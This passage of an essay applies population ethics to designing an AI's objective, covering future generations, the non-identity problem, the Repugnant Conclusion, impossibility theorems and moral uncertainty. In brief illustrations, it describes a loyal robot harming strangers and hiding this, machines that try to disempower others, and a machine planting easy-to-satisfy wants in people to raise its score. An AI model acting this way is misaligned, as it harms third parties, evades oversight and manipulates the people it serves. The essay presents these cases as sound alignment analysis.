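Using both views counts the future twice. Each future islander's benefit counts once at full weight and again through ten people's concern, for a combined weight of 1.01 or 1.1. This double counting doesn't change the decision here, but it can in other cases. Suppose rationing takes 105 units of well-being from each living person and the caring factor is 0.01. The changes in everyone's own well-being add up to −1,050 + 1,000 = −50, so rationing is wrong on the direct view. Each living person's utility falls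 by 95, so it is wrong on the indirect view too. But adding all the utilities gives −950 + 1,000 = +50, so a machine that combines the views would ration.

The distortion grows with the number of people who care. With a thousand living islanders and a factor of 0.01, each future person would have a weight of 11 under the combined method, and 10 even on the indirect view, against 1 for a living person. This also suggests that a fixed factor per person doesn't describe well how people care about others. Someone who would give up 1 unit so that a thousand strangers could gain 1 each probably wouldn't give up a thousand units for a million strangers.

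The obvious remedy, adding up only people's own well-being and ignoring their concern for others, can break the Pareto condition. Suppose two parents each have a caring factor of 0.6 for their child, and a holiday would lower each parent's own well-being by 1.1 units and raise the child's by 2. Each parent's utility rises by 0.6 × 2 − 1.1 = 0.1, so all three want to go. But their total well-being changes by 2 − 2.2 = −0.2, so the machine cancels the trip. A designer who gives future people direct standing must therefore either let the affection of the living add to future people's weight or accept that the machine will sometimes overrule everybody.

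### Does the argument about animals carry over?

Russell takes the indirect view of animals. He argues that human preferences already include concern for animals, and he finds it hard to defend asking people to build machines that care more about animals than people do. He expects machines to help animals anyway by making people's decisions less shortsighted, and to adapt if people come to care about animals more. In a note he adds that designers could include animals directly in the machine's objective, but if the weights matched how much people care, the machine would behave as before. Giving each animal the same weight as a person would be catastrophic, since Antarctic krill alone outnumber people fifty thousand to one.

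The point about matching weights also applies to future people. A machine that gives each future islander a direct weight of 0.1 makes the same choices as one that serves only the ten living islanders, each with a caring factor of 0.01. The remaining dispute is whether future people may get more weight than living people's concern would give them.

The comparison with animals is much less helpful on that question. Future people are human, and they will care a good deal about their own lives. A machine that gives them extra weight gives them more than the humans now alive do, but not more than humans do if "humans" includes everyone who will ever live. It is also not enough for the machine to adapt later, because the water may be gone by the time the thousand islanders exist.

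The argument from numbers carries over better. *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations* (Law, Young and Syropoulos, 2026) cites a conservative estimate that about 19 billion people will be born by 2200, more than twice as many as are alive now. If each of them counted as much as a living person, the living might have to give up nearly everything that later people could use better. That is a reason to limit what the machine can require of the living, but it doesn't show that future people should have no weight of their own.

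Russell's argument about living people counts against the indirect view. He considers a robot that is loyal only to Harriet, its owner. If she cares about others, the robot will treat them well. If she doesn't, it may delay somebody's plane to free her evening, or take money from strangers' bank accounts. Making Harriet liable for what it does would only lead the robot to avoid detection. Russell concludes that a loyal machine can't work unless it also considers other people's preferences. The indirect view makes the machine loyal in this way to a whole generation, and people born later are worse placed than the delayed passengers because they can't complain.

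Russell also describes the opposite failure. Harriet comes home hungry after a long day, and her robot, which weighs everyone equally, tells her that people in Somalia need its help more and leaves. Nobody would buy such a robot, so it would help no one. He suggests giving the robot some loyalty to its owner, and perhaps having society compensate her for its work elsewhere. Future people can't pay that compensation, so living people would have to want such a machine enough to bear its costs themselves.

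### Who gets a say

Whoever builds the machine must decide in advance whether the unborn count in their own right. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the design of any AI that follows society's views into three decisions: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Designers who hope to avoid ethics by letting the AI work out what society wants must still make all three, Baum argues, because someone has to choose the first participants before the process can start. In the United States, for example, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

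Baum thinks leaving children out may do limited harm, because their parents have standing and invest heavily in them. He thinks future generations are at greater risk, since people tend to value later events and later people less. His example is a self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to drive. Driving faster saves the passengers time, but everyone else bears the pollution, including people not yet born. In one study he cites, different driving programs changed the energy efficiency of self-driving cars by 13 percent, which would be a very large difference across a worldwide fleet.

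But even if future people have standing, the machine still has to learn what they want, and Baum sees no way to do this except through living proxies who try to speak for them. If each person then has one vote, the unborn could outvote everybody alive. People would also have a reason to manipulate who is born. Baum notes in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that those who want to influence such an AI could try to change the makeup of society, for example through fertility policy.

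The economist Stephen Marglin took the opposite position in 1963. Baum reports that he considered it axiomatic that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of current members of the political community. On this view, voters decide how much to protect their descendants. This fits well with Russell's idea of a machine that serves people instead of improving them. The weakness of Marglin's position is that it infers how much future people should matter from how much living people care about them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, objects to such inferences in general because people can be mistaken in what they do and believe.

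A more radical argument holds that someone who doesn't exist has no interests or rights, so people who drain an aquifer today wrong nobody who comes later. The natural reply is that a complaint about an act can arise decades after it. Suppose a builder saves money on the concrete for a school, and forty years later the roof falls on an eight-year-old girl. She didn't exist when he mixed the concrete, but it would be odd to say he hadn't wronged her. Russell makes a similar point by imagining people in 2099 who want to override preferences that people in 2019 built into their machines. He thinks they should be able to, because "it is they and their descendants who have to live with the consequences".

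The reply works only for people who will exist. It is clearest when the girl would have been born whatever the builder did, because her complaint is harder to state if the same decision led to her birth. It also supports protecting future people from harm better than it supports giving them an equal share in every decision. For example, the girl can complain about the roof, but she has little basis for complaining that nobody considered her favorite color when painting the walls.

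### How much the living care

If living people cared enough about their descendants, the two views would usually recommend the same thing. One experiment suggests that most people do care, but that their concern can easily fail to protect anyone. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, *Nature*, 2014) introduced the intergenerational goods game, in which five players form a generation and share a pool of 100 units. Each player may take up to 20. The pool refills for the next five players if the group takes no more than 50 in total; otherwise, every later generation gets nothing. After each generation there is an 80 percent chance of another.

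When players chose individually, 68 percent took 10 units or fewer, a sustainable share. Yet only 4 of the 18 pools that could have passed to a second generation were still full. Two lasted to the third generation and none to the fourth. In most groups, a minority of players emptied the pool.

In another 20 games the players voted, and everyone received the median of the five proposed amounts. All 20 pools survived to the end. Voting let three restrained players overrule two greedy ones. It also reassured people who were willing to hold back but feared that others would make their sacrifice pointless, and the share of restrained players rose to 88 percent. Voting remained largely effective when the researchers made restraint more expensive or a next generation less likely. It failed when the vote bound only three players and the other two could take what they liked. In simulations based on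 the players' choices, 84 percent of pools lasted 15 generations under full voting, compared with 1.5 percent under partial voting.

The rules of the game also imply a caring factor. Suppose four of the five players take 10 units each, so the fifth can save the pool by taking 10 instead of 20. On average four more generations would follow, and if they all showed restraint they would receive 200 units between them. Giving up 10 units is worthwhile to her if her caring factor is above 0.05. If she expects the next generation to empty the pool, the expected benefit is only 80 units, and her factor must be above 0.125. Many players behaved as if their factors were at least that high, although some may have thought that 10 was a fair share. The later generations were other participants in the experiment, so the game doesn't test concern for the unborn directly.

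*The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020) found the same basic failure in a laboratory version with higher stakes and groups of three. Each player received €10, and the group had to give up €15 in total for the next group to get anything. Of 17 sequences, 5 reached the second generation, 2 the third and none the fourth. Letting players pay to punish members of their own group helped, but still only 3 of 18 sequences reached the fourth generation.

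These results are a problem for a machine that learns preferences from behavior. If it watched the version of the game without voting, it could easily conclude that players who took 20 units didn't care about later players, when some of them just no longer trusted the others in their group to hold back. And if it served only three of the five players, it might satisfy them perfectly and still fail to save the pool.

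Small changes in the situation also affect how much people leave for others. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021), players cooperated more when they had a 50 percent chance of being in the next generation themselves, except when they also heard recordings of people chatting. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (2021) describes a laboratory game by Kamijo and colleagues in which groups of three acted more sustainably when one member served as a deputy for future generations.

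Surveys find widespread concern for future generations, though the results depend on the wording of the question. *Responsibility to future generations* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2024) analyzes answers given by 109,513 people in 34 European countries between 2009 and 2011. In every country but Latvia, where the figure was 48 percent, a majority agreed that reforms should benefit future generations even at some sacrifice now. Political ideology made almost no difference. But in surveys from 1988 and 2008 that asked about future generations as a reason to protect the environment, support ranged from 25 to 79 percent.

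People can agree to unspecified sacrifices without giving anything up, and measures closer to feeling suggest less concern for the future. In *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, Coleman and DeSteno (2024) found across four experiments with 4,698 people that participants felt less empathy for someone suffering in the future than for someone suffering now, even when they expected the pain to be the same. People also differ widely. In eight studies with 6,866 participants, Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) found that roughly 20 percent were equally concerned about all future generations.

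Law and colleagues asked about 500 Americans how far into the future their moral concern reached, counting 25 years as a generation. On average, it fell to zero after 28 generations, or 700 years. Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21 generations on a scale that stopped at 50. A second group of about 500, asked to guess the average, put it at only 21 generations. If people underestimate how far others' concern reaches, some may leave less for the future than they would like, as the players without a vote did.

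The first group also said how many future generations elected officials should consider when making laws, and the average was 16, or about 400 years. This is a preference of living people about whose interests should count, so a machine that served only the living would have to satisfy it too. It could do so only by giving people born over the next four centuries some weight in its decisions. The survey didn't measure how much of their own well-being respondents would give up for this, so the machine couldn't determine from it how large that weight should be.

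## When the choice decides who will exist

The islanders' groundwater case was easy to add up because the same thousand people would live there later, whatever the ten living islanders decided. Suppose instead that the decision affects who is born. If the ten pump freely, farms expand and workers arrive from elsewhere, so different couples form, as they would beside Ana's reservoir. Couples who would have met anyway have their children at different times, and a child conceived a month later grows from a different egg and sperm, so it is a different child. These differences spread with each generation, and after a century or two the island may have no inhabitants who would also have existed under rationing.

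Suppose pumping leads to 1,000 people with a utility of 10 each, and rationing leads to 1,000 different people with a utility of 11 each. A woman born on the drier island is glad to be alive. If the ten had chosen rationing, she would never have existed, and neither would anyone else born there in her time, so pumping was worse for none of them. Most people still think the ten chose the worse future. Derek Parfit called this conflict the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons*.

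Parfit doubted that an appeal to rights solves the whole problem. One could argue that the ten violated the woman's right to enough water, even though she owes her existence to the violation. But someone who is glad to be alive might well waive such a right, and the future with less water would still look worse.

Harsanyi's theorem relies on the Pareto condition, which concerns what everyone who counts prefers, so a machine has to know who counts. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, describe two theories that would settle this. Presentism counts only past and present people, and necessitarianism counts only people who will exist whatever one chooses. Either way, the ten living islanders count and none of the later thousand do, so the machine pumps. But it would also pump if the later islanders were going to live in misery, which is very hard to accept.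 Russell's rule of following the current preferences of current humans has the same result unless the ten care about the later islanders.

Parfit suggested comparing the two groups as if they were the same people. If equally many people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. The machine can then add up as before, and rationing comes out ahead, 11,000 to 10,000. This means accepting that a future can be better without being better for anyone. The machine also has to compare how well off different people are, which it may not be able to infer from their choices alone.

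Parfit's suggestion covers only choices where the number of people stays the same, and real policies rarely meet that condition. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* points out that the options for climate policy differ in how many people will live, how good their lives will be and who they will be.

### The missing zero

Adding the same constant to everyone's utility doesn't change the ranking of the options if the same people will exist whichever is chosen, but it can reverse the ranking if the options differ in how many people will exist.

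Suppose one policy leads to 100 people with a utility of 10 each, and another leads to 90 people with a utility of 12 each. The totals are 1,000 and 1,080, so the smaller population has the higher total. If we add 10 to each person's utility, the totals become 2,000 and 1,980, and the larger population has the higher total. Adding a constant c to each person's utility raises the first total by 100c and the second by 90c, so the two totals are equal when c is 8.

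Both sets of numbers represent the same preferences, so a machine that has learned everything about what these people would choose could use either. To compare the two policies, it also needs a zero point, the utility level at which an extra life makes the world neither better nor worse.

Russell's two-film test doesn't supply that level. Ana can say which of two lives she prefers, but there is no film of never having existed. Whether she wants to go on living is a different question, since the choice there is between a longer life and a shorter one. She might wish she had never been born and still want to live for her children's sake.

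The nearest substitute is a blank film, representing a whole life spent unconscious. Ana could rank it against the others, and the machine could set its utility to zero. But her preferences cover everything she cares about, so her ranking would also depend on what happened to her family while she was unconscious. The machine's designers would also have to add the ethical assumption that an extra life at that level makes the world neither better nor worse, since her ranking doesn't show this.

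Some writers doubt that utility has a zero point. In *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023), the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q, calls utility a theoretical construct for comparing ways of distributing resources, not a number in people's heads. On that view, a utility scale can work well for a fixed community without giving any guidance on how large the community should be.

### Three rules for counting

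In *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell describes Harsanyi's result as a proof that one should maximize average utility. For a fixed population, this is the same as maximizing total utility, because the average is the total divided by a constant number of people. When the population size varies, the two rules can lead to different choices, and there are other rules as well.

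The total rule adds up everyone's utility. The average rule divides that sum by the number of people. A critical-level rule subtracts a fixed amount, α, from each person's utility before adding, so an extra life improves the world only if its utility is above α. Suppose zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. The rules then rank 100 people at utility 10 against 1,100 people at utility 1 as follows:

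| Rule | 100 people at 10 | 1,100 people at 1 | Better population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,100 | Larger |
| Average | 10 | 1 | Smaller |
| Critical level, α = 2 | 100 × 8 = 800 | 1,100 × (−1) = −1,100 | Smaller |
| Critical level, α = 0.05 | 100 × 9.95 = 995 | 1,100 × 0.95 = 1,045 | Larger |

The critical-level rule's ranking reverses when α is 0.1. For a machine, choosing α is the same decision as choosing the zero point of the utility scale, because adding 10 to everyone's utility under the total rule has the same effect as leaving the utilities alone and setting α to −10.

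The average rule is the only one of the three that doesn't need a zero point. Adding 10 to everyone's score turns averages of 10 and 12 into 20 and 22, and the order stays the same. That makes the rule attractive for a machine that knows only preferences, once it has a common scale for comparing people. But the average covers everyone who ever lives, so, oddly, whether a couple's child would make the world better depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

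Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson (1995) ruled this out in *Intertemporal Population Ethics* with an axiom that the utilities of the dead should not affect present decisions. With some other conditions, the axiom leads to a family of critical-level rules, which can also give extra weight to the worse off. They later extended Harsanyi's theorem to risky choices in which the population varies. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) reached a similar result from weaker assumptions in *Utilitarianism with and without Expected Utility*. They include nonexistence in the ranking that compares how well off people are. If that ranking obeys the usual axioms, the machine adds up utilities, with nonexistence set at zero.

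So Harsanyi's sum can still apply when the population varies, but only because these theorems take the comparison between existing and not existing as an input. Blackorby and his co-authors start with a scale on which zero means a neutral life, and they still don't determine the value of α. In the theorem by McCarthy and his co-authors, if existence can't be compared with nonexistence, populations of different sizes are mostly unranked.

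### The Repugnant Conclusion

Under the total rule, a large enough number of barely tolerable lives outweighs any number of wonderful ones. Russell illustrates this with a series of doublings. At first there are 100 people, each with a utility of 10, for a total of 1,000. Doubling the population while making each person a tenth worse off gives 200 people at 9, for a higher total of 1,800. After 22 doublings, there are about 419 million people, each with a utility just under 1. Every step is an improvement under the rule. Parfit named the result the Repugnant Conclusion. The conclusion is that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there is some much larger imaginable population that would be better, although its members' lives are barely worth living.

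Someone who dislikes the total rule can still end up there, by a route that never mentions totals as a goal.

1. Begin with 100 people at 10.
2. Raise these people to 10.1, and add 1,000 people at 0.05 who take nothing from them. The original people are all better off, and the newcomers have lives just worth living. It is hard to see how the world has become worse.
3. Now bring everyone to a utility of 1. The total rises from 1,060 to 1,100, the average rises from about 0.96 to 1, and the inequality is gone. This looks like an improvement.
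4. If the third population is better than the second, and the second is no worse than the first, then the third is better than the first. So 1,100 people at 1 are better than 100 people at 10.

The same steps lead from 1,100 people at 1 to 12,100 people at 0.1, and then to larger populations at still lower levels. The fourth step assumes a complete ranking, in which, for any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good. It also assumes transitivity, which the machine must satisfy under Harsanyi's second premise.

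The average rule blocks the argument at the second step, because the newcomers lower the average from 10 to less than 1. A critical level of 2 also blocks it, since 1,000 people at 0.05 count for −1,950. Both rules therefore count adding people with lives worth living as a loss, which creates other problems.

### The Sadistic Conclusion

Under the average rule, adding a few miserable people can lower the average less than adding many happy people. The earlier example had 100 people at 10. Adding 1,000 people at 9 lowers the average to 10,000 / 1,100, or about 9.09. Adding 4 people in torment, at −10, lowers it only to 960 / 104, or about 9.23. A machine using the average rule would therefore add the 4 people in torment. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion.

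A critical-level rule can't go wrong quite so badly, because it penalizes only lives below α. But if α is 2, adding 100 people at 1 changes the total by 100 × (1 − 2) = −100, while adding 5 people at −10 changes it by 5 × (−10 − 2) = −60, so the machine would again choose to add the 5 miserable people.

Lowering the critical level α shrinks the range of good lives that count as a loss, but it also brings back the Repugnant Conclusion. If α is 2, 8,100 people at 2.1 score 810 and rank above 100 people at 10, who score 800. How bad that is depends on what a life at 2.1 is like, which again depends on where the zero is set.

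### Why no rule satisfies everyone

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems showing that such problems extend beyond these three rules. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) presents one of the simplest, which has four conditions, each qualified by "other things being equal".

- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, everyone in the first is equally well off, and all of them are better off than anyone in the second, then the first is better.
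- **Dominance Addition.** Adding people with lives worth living, while making everyone else better off, doesn't make a population worse.
- **Inequality Aversion.** Take any high, middle and low level of welfare, and any group at the high level. There is some larger group at the low level such that putting both groups at the middle level would be at least as good as leaving them unequal.
- **Quality.** At least one population of equally and very well-off people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.

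No complete and transitive ranking meets all four. Let H be the excellent population that Quality requires, with everyone at welfare level 100, and suppose lives at levels 1 to 3 are barely worth living. Dominance Addition implies that raising everyone in H to 101 and adding any number of people at 1 gives a population at least as good as H. Inequality Aversion implies that, if enough people are added, putting everyone at 2 is at least as good as that. Egalitarian Dominance implies that the same number of people at 3 would be better still. So a huge population at 3 is better than H, but Quality requires H to be at least as good.

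The proof uses no sums or averages. It requires only judgments about which lives are better than others and which are worth living, so it holds even if welfare can't be measured precisely. Arrhenius uses the same strategy in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* to answer a theorist who hoped to escape Parfit's paradox by denying that welfare differences are measurable. A machine whose welfare scale has no zero point can't identify which lives are worth living, so it can't apply Quality or Dominance Addition. But this is hardly an escape, because the machine then has no basis for judging when to add people.

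Greaves (2017), in *Population axiology*, concludes that choosing a theory seems to mean choosing which intuition one is least unwilling to give up. Supporters of the total rule give up Quality. The average rule and any critical level above zero violate Dominance Addition. People must give up Inequality Aversion if they think that no number of slightly better lives can make up for losing excellent ones.

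Simon Knutsson objects that most of Arrhenius's theorems assume that making happy people happier can counterbalance someone else's negative welfare. He considers such trades immoral, so the theorems don't trouble him. His objection doesn't apply to the theorem above, which involves only lives worth living. Anyone who shares his view would need a separate reason to reject one of its four conditions.

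### Giving up Quality

In 2021, 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers, including Zuber, Venkatesh, Broome, Pivato, Greaves and Ord, published *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* in the journal *Utilitas*. They write that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and that other properties of the theory may be decisive. The conclusion follows from many plausible principles, but they see this as no reason to doubt that ethics makes sense. They don't endorse the total rule and take no position on whether avoiding the conclusion would be desirable.

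The signatories disagree about why. Some distrust the intuition because people are bad at grasping large numbers and at seeing how small benefits add up. People may also imagine themselves in the smaller, happier population, or picture a life "barely worth living" as a bad one. Others think such a huge population could never exist, so the rules might lead to the same decision in every real choice. A few suspect that "a life worth living" has no clear meaning outside a particular context. Some hold that one must first decide which additional lives make a world better, and that this decision sets the zero point for well-being.

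Parfit (2016) had already answered the point about large numbers by arguing that even people who can't imagine such numbers can understand the belief that no number of barely worthwhile lives would be better than many very good ones. This seems right, although understanding a belief doesn't make it true. As Zuber and colleagues note, Parfit conceded in a 2017 paper that he had been mistaken to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions are implausible.

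Dropping Quality doesn't solve the problem. Some theorists accept the Repugnant Conclusion, so Arrhenius's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) replaces the ban on it with a condition that is harder to reject. The total rule implies something worse than the Repugnant Conclusion. It ranks 100 people at −10 together with 2,100 people at 1, a total of 1,100, above 100 people at 10, a total of 1,000. Someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion may still reject this ranking because the higher-ranked world also contains 100 people in torment.

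The joint statement means that a designer can keep the total rule as a candidate, but it gives no guidance on where to set the rule's zero.

### Russell's missing axioms

After describing the Repugnant Conclusion, Russell writes, "I suspect we are missing some fundamental axioms." He has in mind something like the axioms that make one person's preferences rational, extended to populations of different sizes and levels of happiness. He thinks the question is urgent because capable machines may consider plans that change the size of the population, as China's government did with its one-child policy. People may well ask machines for help with climate change, and some solutions could limit population. But if larger populations are better, humanity should work much harder on living beyond Earth. A machine's calculations might also lead it to the Repugnant Conclusion, or to a tiny population of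 supremely happy people.

Russell therefore wants people to work out which theory avoids unacceptable consequences before they make such decisions or entrust them to machines. Arrhenius's theorems make it doubtful that more axioms would help, because the plausible ones already contradict one another and adding another doesn't remove the contradiction. A new principle could still help by giving people a good reason to drop an old one, but philosophers have looked for such a reason since 1984.

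### An objective that stays uncertain

Eckersley, who worked at the Partnership on AI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues instead that it would be irresponsible to build any one of the unpleasant conclusions into a machine while people disagree this much. He thinks machines that make high-stakes decisions should not have a complete ranking of outcomes.

Eckersley thinks the problem remains even if the machine learns its objective from people. Supervisors who compare populations two at a time will give answers that reflect the conflicting conditions, and a machine that turns those answers into one complete ranking must violate some of those conditions. In a footnote, he worries that assistance games, because they pool the preferences of people who already exist, may commit the machine to favoring the present before anybody has discussed whether it should.

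He considers two kinds of uncertain objective. In the first, the machine's ranking has gaps, so sometimes neither of two populations is better, yet they aren't equally good. In a theory of Broome's, for example, the critical level is vague. Suppose it could be anywhere from 0 to 4, and the machine ranks one population above another only if it is better at every level in that range. Then 90 people at 12 beat 100 people at 10, because the smaller population's total is higher by 80 + 10α, where α is the critical level. But the machine can't rank 100 people at 10 against 1,100 people at 1, because the larger population is better if the critical level is 0 and worse if it is 4.

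Eckersley proves that a machine cannot avoid a theorem like Arrhenius's by leaving only one comparison undecided. If it accepts three of the four comparisons in the proof, transitivity determines the fourth, so the machine must leave at least two undecided.

In the second kind, the machine assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating each condition add up to at least 1. This means at least one condition has a 25 percent or greater chance of being violated. For a theorem whose proof uses a cycle of n comparisons, this minimum is 1/n.

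The machine still has to act, and Eckersley suggests that it could take the option most likely to be best if that option leads by a clear margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. He also lists doing nothing, choosing at random and looking harder for an option that is clearly better, and admits that none of these is ideal. Any supervisors the machine consults will be people alive now. Doing nothing is especially awkward here, because if the machine can't decide about the groundwater, the pumps keep running, and that also determines who will exist.

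Eckersley also conjectures that powerful machines with objectives that are open-ended and certain will nearly always try to disempower others, and that machines with uncertain objectives won't do so unless others threaten a wide range of goals. He offers no proof of either claim.

### Betting on the right rule

Russell's machine could weight the population rules by their probabilities, as it does with possible preferences, but this would again produce one complete ranking, with all the problems that Arrhenius's theorems imply. Greaves and Ord found that as the numbers of people grow, this ranking comes to match that of the total rule or a critical-level rule, even if the machine assigns that rule a probability below one half.

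Suppose a machine gives the average rule a probability of 99 percent and the total rule 1 percent, and treats one unit of average utility as worth as much as one unit of total utility. It is considering whether to add one person with a utility of 1 to a population of n people who each have a utility of 10. Under the total rule, this is a gain of 1 however large n is. Under the average rule, it is a loss of 9/(n + 1), which shrinks as n grows. The expected value is 0.01 − 0.99 × 9/(n + 1), which is positive when n is greater than 890. If the machine gave average utility a million times more weight, the expected value would still turn positive once n passed about 891 million.

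If the machine also gives some probability to critical-level rules, it acts on an average of the rules' critical levels, weighted by probability, with the total rule's level counted as zero. With 40 percent in the total rule and 10 percent in a rule with critical level α, the machine acts as if it had 50 percent in a rule with level α/5. It then faces a version of the Repugnant Conclusion in which it prefers a huge enough population with lives just above that level to any smaller, happier one.

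Greaves and Ord think this could affect real decisions. They imagine that each person alive gives up 0.1 percent of lifetime well-being to cut the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 7 billion people per century, the sacrifice's net gain under the total rule is 99 times its net loss under a theory that counts only existing people. Even someone who thinks the second theory is nearly a hundred times more likely should then make the sacrifice.

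These figures depend on comparing what is at stake under different theories, which have no common unit. One of Greaves and Ord's examples compares 4 people at 50 with 16 people at 25. The larger population's total is 200 higher and its average is 25 lower, so it seems clearly better if the total and average rules are equally probable. But multiplying the average rule's numbers by a million reverses the result without changing any of that rule's rankings. The choice of units doesn't affect the final result for a population that grows without limit, but it can decide any actual case. Greaves and Ord set the units by assuming that helping someone who already exists has the same value under each theory. They concede that their practical conclusions may not hold under some other methods of comparison.

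The deeper objection is that a theory shouldn't win just because it assigns higher stakes to the choice. Greaves and Ord compare this with an unarmed mugger who promises an astronomical reward for your wallet. However unlikely you think he is to pay, he can always name a reward large enough to make handing it over worthwhile in expectation. They reply that acting on small chances of large losses is often sensible, as when people insure their homes, and that a fair-minded person should give the total rule or a critical-level rule at least a 1 percent chance of being right. But they accept that someone could reasonably take their results as a reason to reject the method. Russell is also skeptical, and questions whether it makes sense to assign probabilities to moral theories as we do to tomorrow's weather.

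To keep the mathematics manageable, Greaves and Ord also leave out theories that don't rank every pair of options. Eckersley recommends such theories, so neither proposal covers how a machine should weigh a theory that doesn't rank two options against one that does.

### When the rules agree

A machine may not need to settle any of this if every plausible rule recommends the same action. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears suggest in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* that this could be true of climate policy, given the facts about climate change. The total, average and critical-level rules all favor rationing the islanders' groundwater if 1,000 people will live there either way, because rationing then gives each of them 11 instead of 10.

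But suppose that pumping supports more farms and leads to 1,200 people at 10, against 1,000 people at 11 under rationing. The total rule now favors pumping by 12,000 to 11,000. The average rule favors rationing, and so does a critical-level rule with the level set above 5. Because pumping leads to 200 more births, the choice now depends on the question that Russell wanted people to settle first.

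## Creating new preferences in order to satisfy them

In the islanders' last choice, pumping won under the total rule because it added 200 people. A machine that maximizes the satisfaction of preferences could go further and create people who are especially easy to please. It could also add no one and instead give existing people wants that are easy to satisfy.

Most philosophers who discuss this use "preference" to mean a single want, such as wanting a cup of tea, rather than a ranking of whole futures. Suppose a machine scores Ana's life by adding the strengths of the wants it satisfies and subtracting the strengths of those it doesn't. Ana wants to learn to fly, with a strength of 10, and the lessons would use up the machine's budget. For the same money, it could make her crave marshmallows, with a strength of 30, and keep her supplied. The lessons score 10. The marshmallows score 20,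 which is 30 minus 10 for her unmet wish to fly, so the machine gives her the craving. The marshmallows come from the blog post *empty universe* (2011), which questions whether satisfying a planted craving does any good. Most people share that doubt, but explaining where the arithmetic goes wrong is harder.

### A strong desire every morning

The best-known case of this kind comes from *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Someone tells you he is about to make your life better, then injects you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. He gives you ample supplies, so you always satisfy it in time. The injection feels neither good nor bad, and you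 spend the rest of each day as you do now.

You would rather not become an addict, and you will always regret having become one, but the regret is much weaker than the desire for the drug you feel each morning. If the regret has a strength of 2 a day and the desire a strength of 20, then after 10,000 days the satisfied desires add up to 200,000 and the regret to 20,000. Parfit calls theories that add up desires in this way summative. They imply that the drug has improved your life by 180,000, which he finds implausible.

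Parfit shows that repairing the theory by ignoring every desire a person would prefer not to have goes too far. Someone in great pain has a very strong desire not to be in that state, and would prefer not to have this desire, since the state wouldn't be painful if they didn't mind it. The repaired theory would ignore the desire and so imply that great pain isn't bad for anyone.

Parfit prefers global theories, which count only preferences about a whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. A global theory doesn't count your morning desires for the drug separately, because you already considered them when you decided you would rather not be an addict. It also avoids a version of the Repugnant Conclusion within one life. Parfit imagines choosing between fifty wonderful years and an indefinitely long life that is always just worth living, with a few small pleasures a day. If a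 wonderful year adds 1,000 and a dull year adds 1, the dull life scores higher after 50,000 years. Parfit would still prefer the fifty years, and on a global theory this preference makes them the better life for him.

Russell's two-film test measures a global preference, because the viewer compares whole lives. A machine that followed the test would not give Ana the craving if she preferred the film of her life without it. But if designers replace her ranking with a running score, such as how many of her current wants the machine has met today, the machine can raise the score by giving her new wants that it can meet.

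Global theories also have a weakness, because a machine might change the global preference too. Parfit's addict always regrets the drug, but a better drug could make her delighted to be an addict. In a milder case, Parfit can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and he will be glad of whichever he chooses. He suggests that the better evening is the one he would be more strongly glad of. By that standard, a machine improves Ana's life if it addicts her and makes her glad enough about it. To rule this out, a designer has to rely on the ranking she has before the injection, which gives her earlier self authority over her later one.

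### Four ways to count a created want

Suppose a machine can choose between two projects. It can make Ana want a particular tea every morning for 100 days, or it can cause a new person, Bea, to be born, who will have 100 wants in her whole life. Every want has a strength of 1. In the good version of each project, the machine satisfies 98 of the 100 wants, and in the bad version only 10.

The simplest view is that satisfied wants add value. In *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, Dietz (2023) calls this view proactive because it recommends acquiring new wants and then satisfying them.

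1. Satisfying a want is good for the person who has it, and leaving it unsatisfied is bad for that person.
2. The greater the balance of satisfied over unsatisfied wants, the better the life.

A new want that the machine satisfies raises the balance, so it makes Ana's life better. If worlds improve in the same way as lives, adding Bea makes the world better. Dietz sees much in favor of this view. You seem to do a friend a favor by introducing her to a hobby she comes to love, and someone who hardly cares about anything seems to be missing something. The view also explains why death is bad for a carefree teenager with no plans, who loses the satisfied wants that a longer life would have brought.

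The philosopher Christoph Fehige holds antifrustrationism. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), he argues at length for the second of these three premises.

1. The value of a world depends only on the preferences in it and on whether they are satisfied or frustrated.
2. Other things being equal, a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference.
3. A frustrated preference is worse than a satisfied one.

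It follows that a frustrated preference is worse than none, and that only frustrated preferences affect a world's value. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes Fehige as writing, "We don’t do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences." In his example, as Dietz reports it, we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish it were red. Kate now has what she wants, but it is hard to believe that we have done her a favor.

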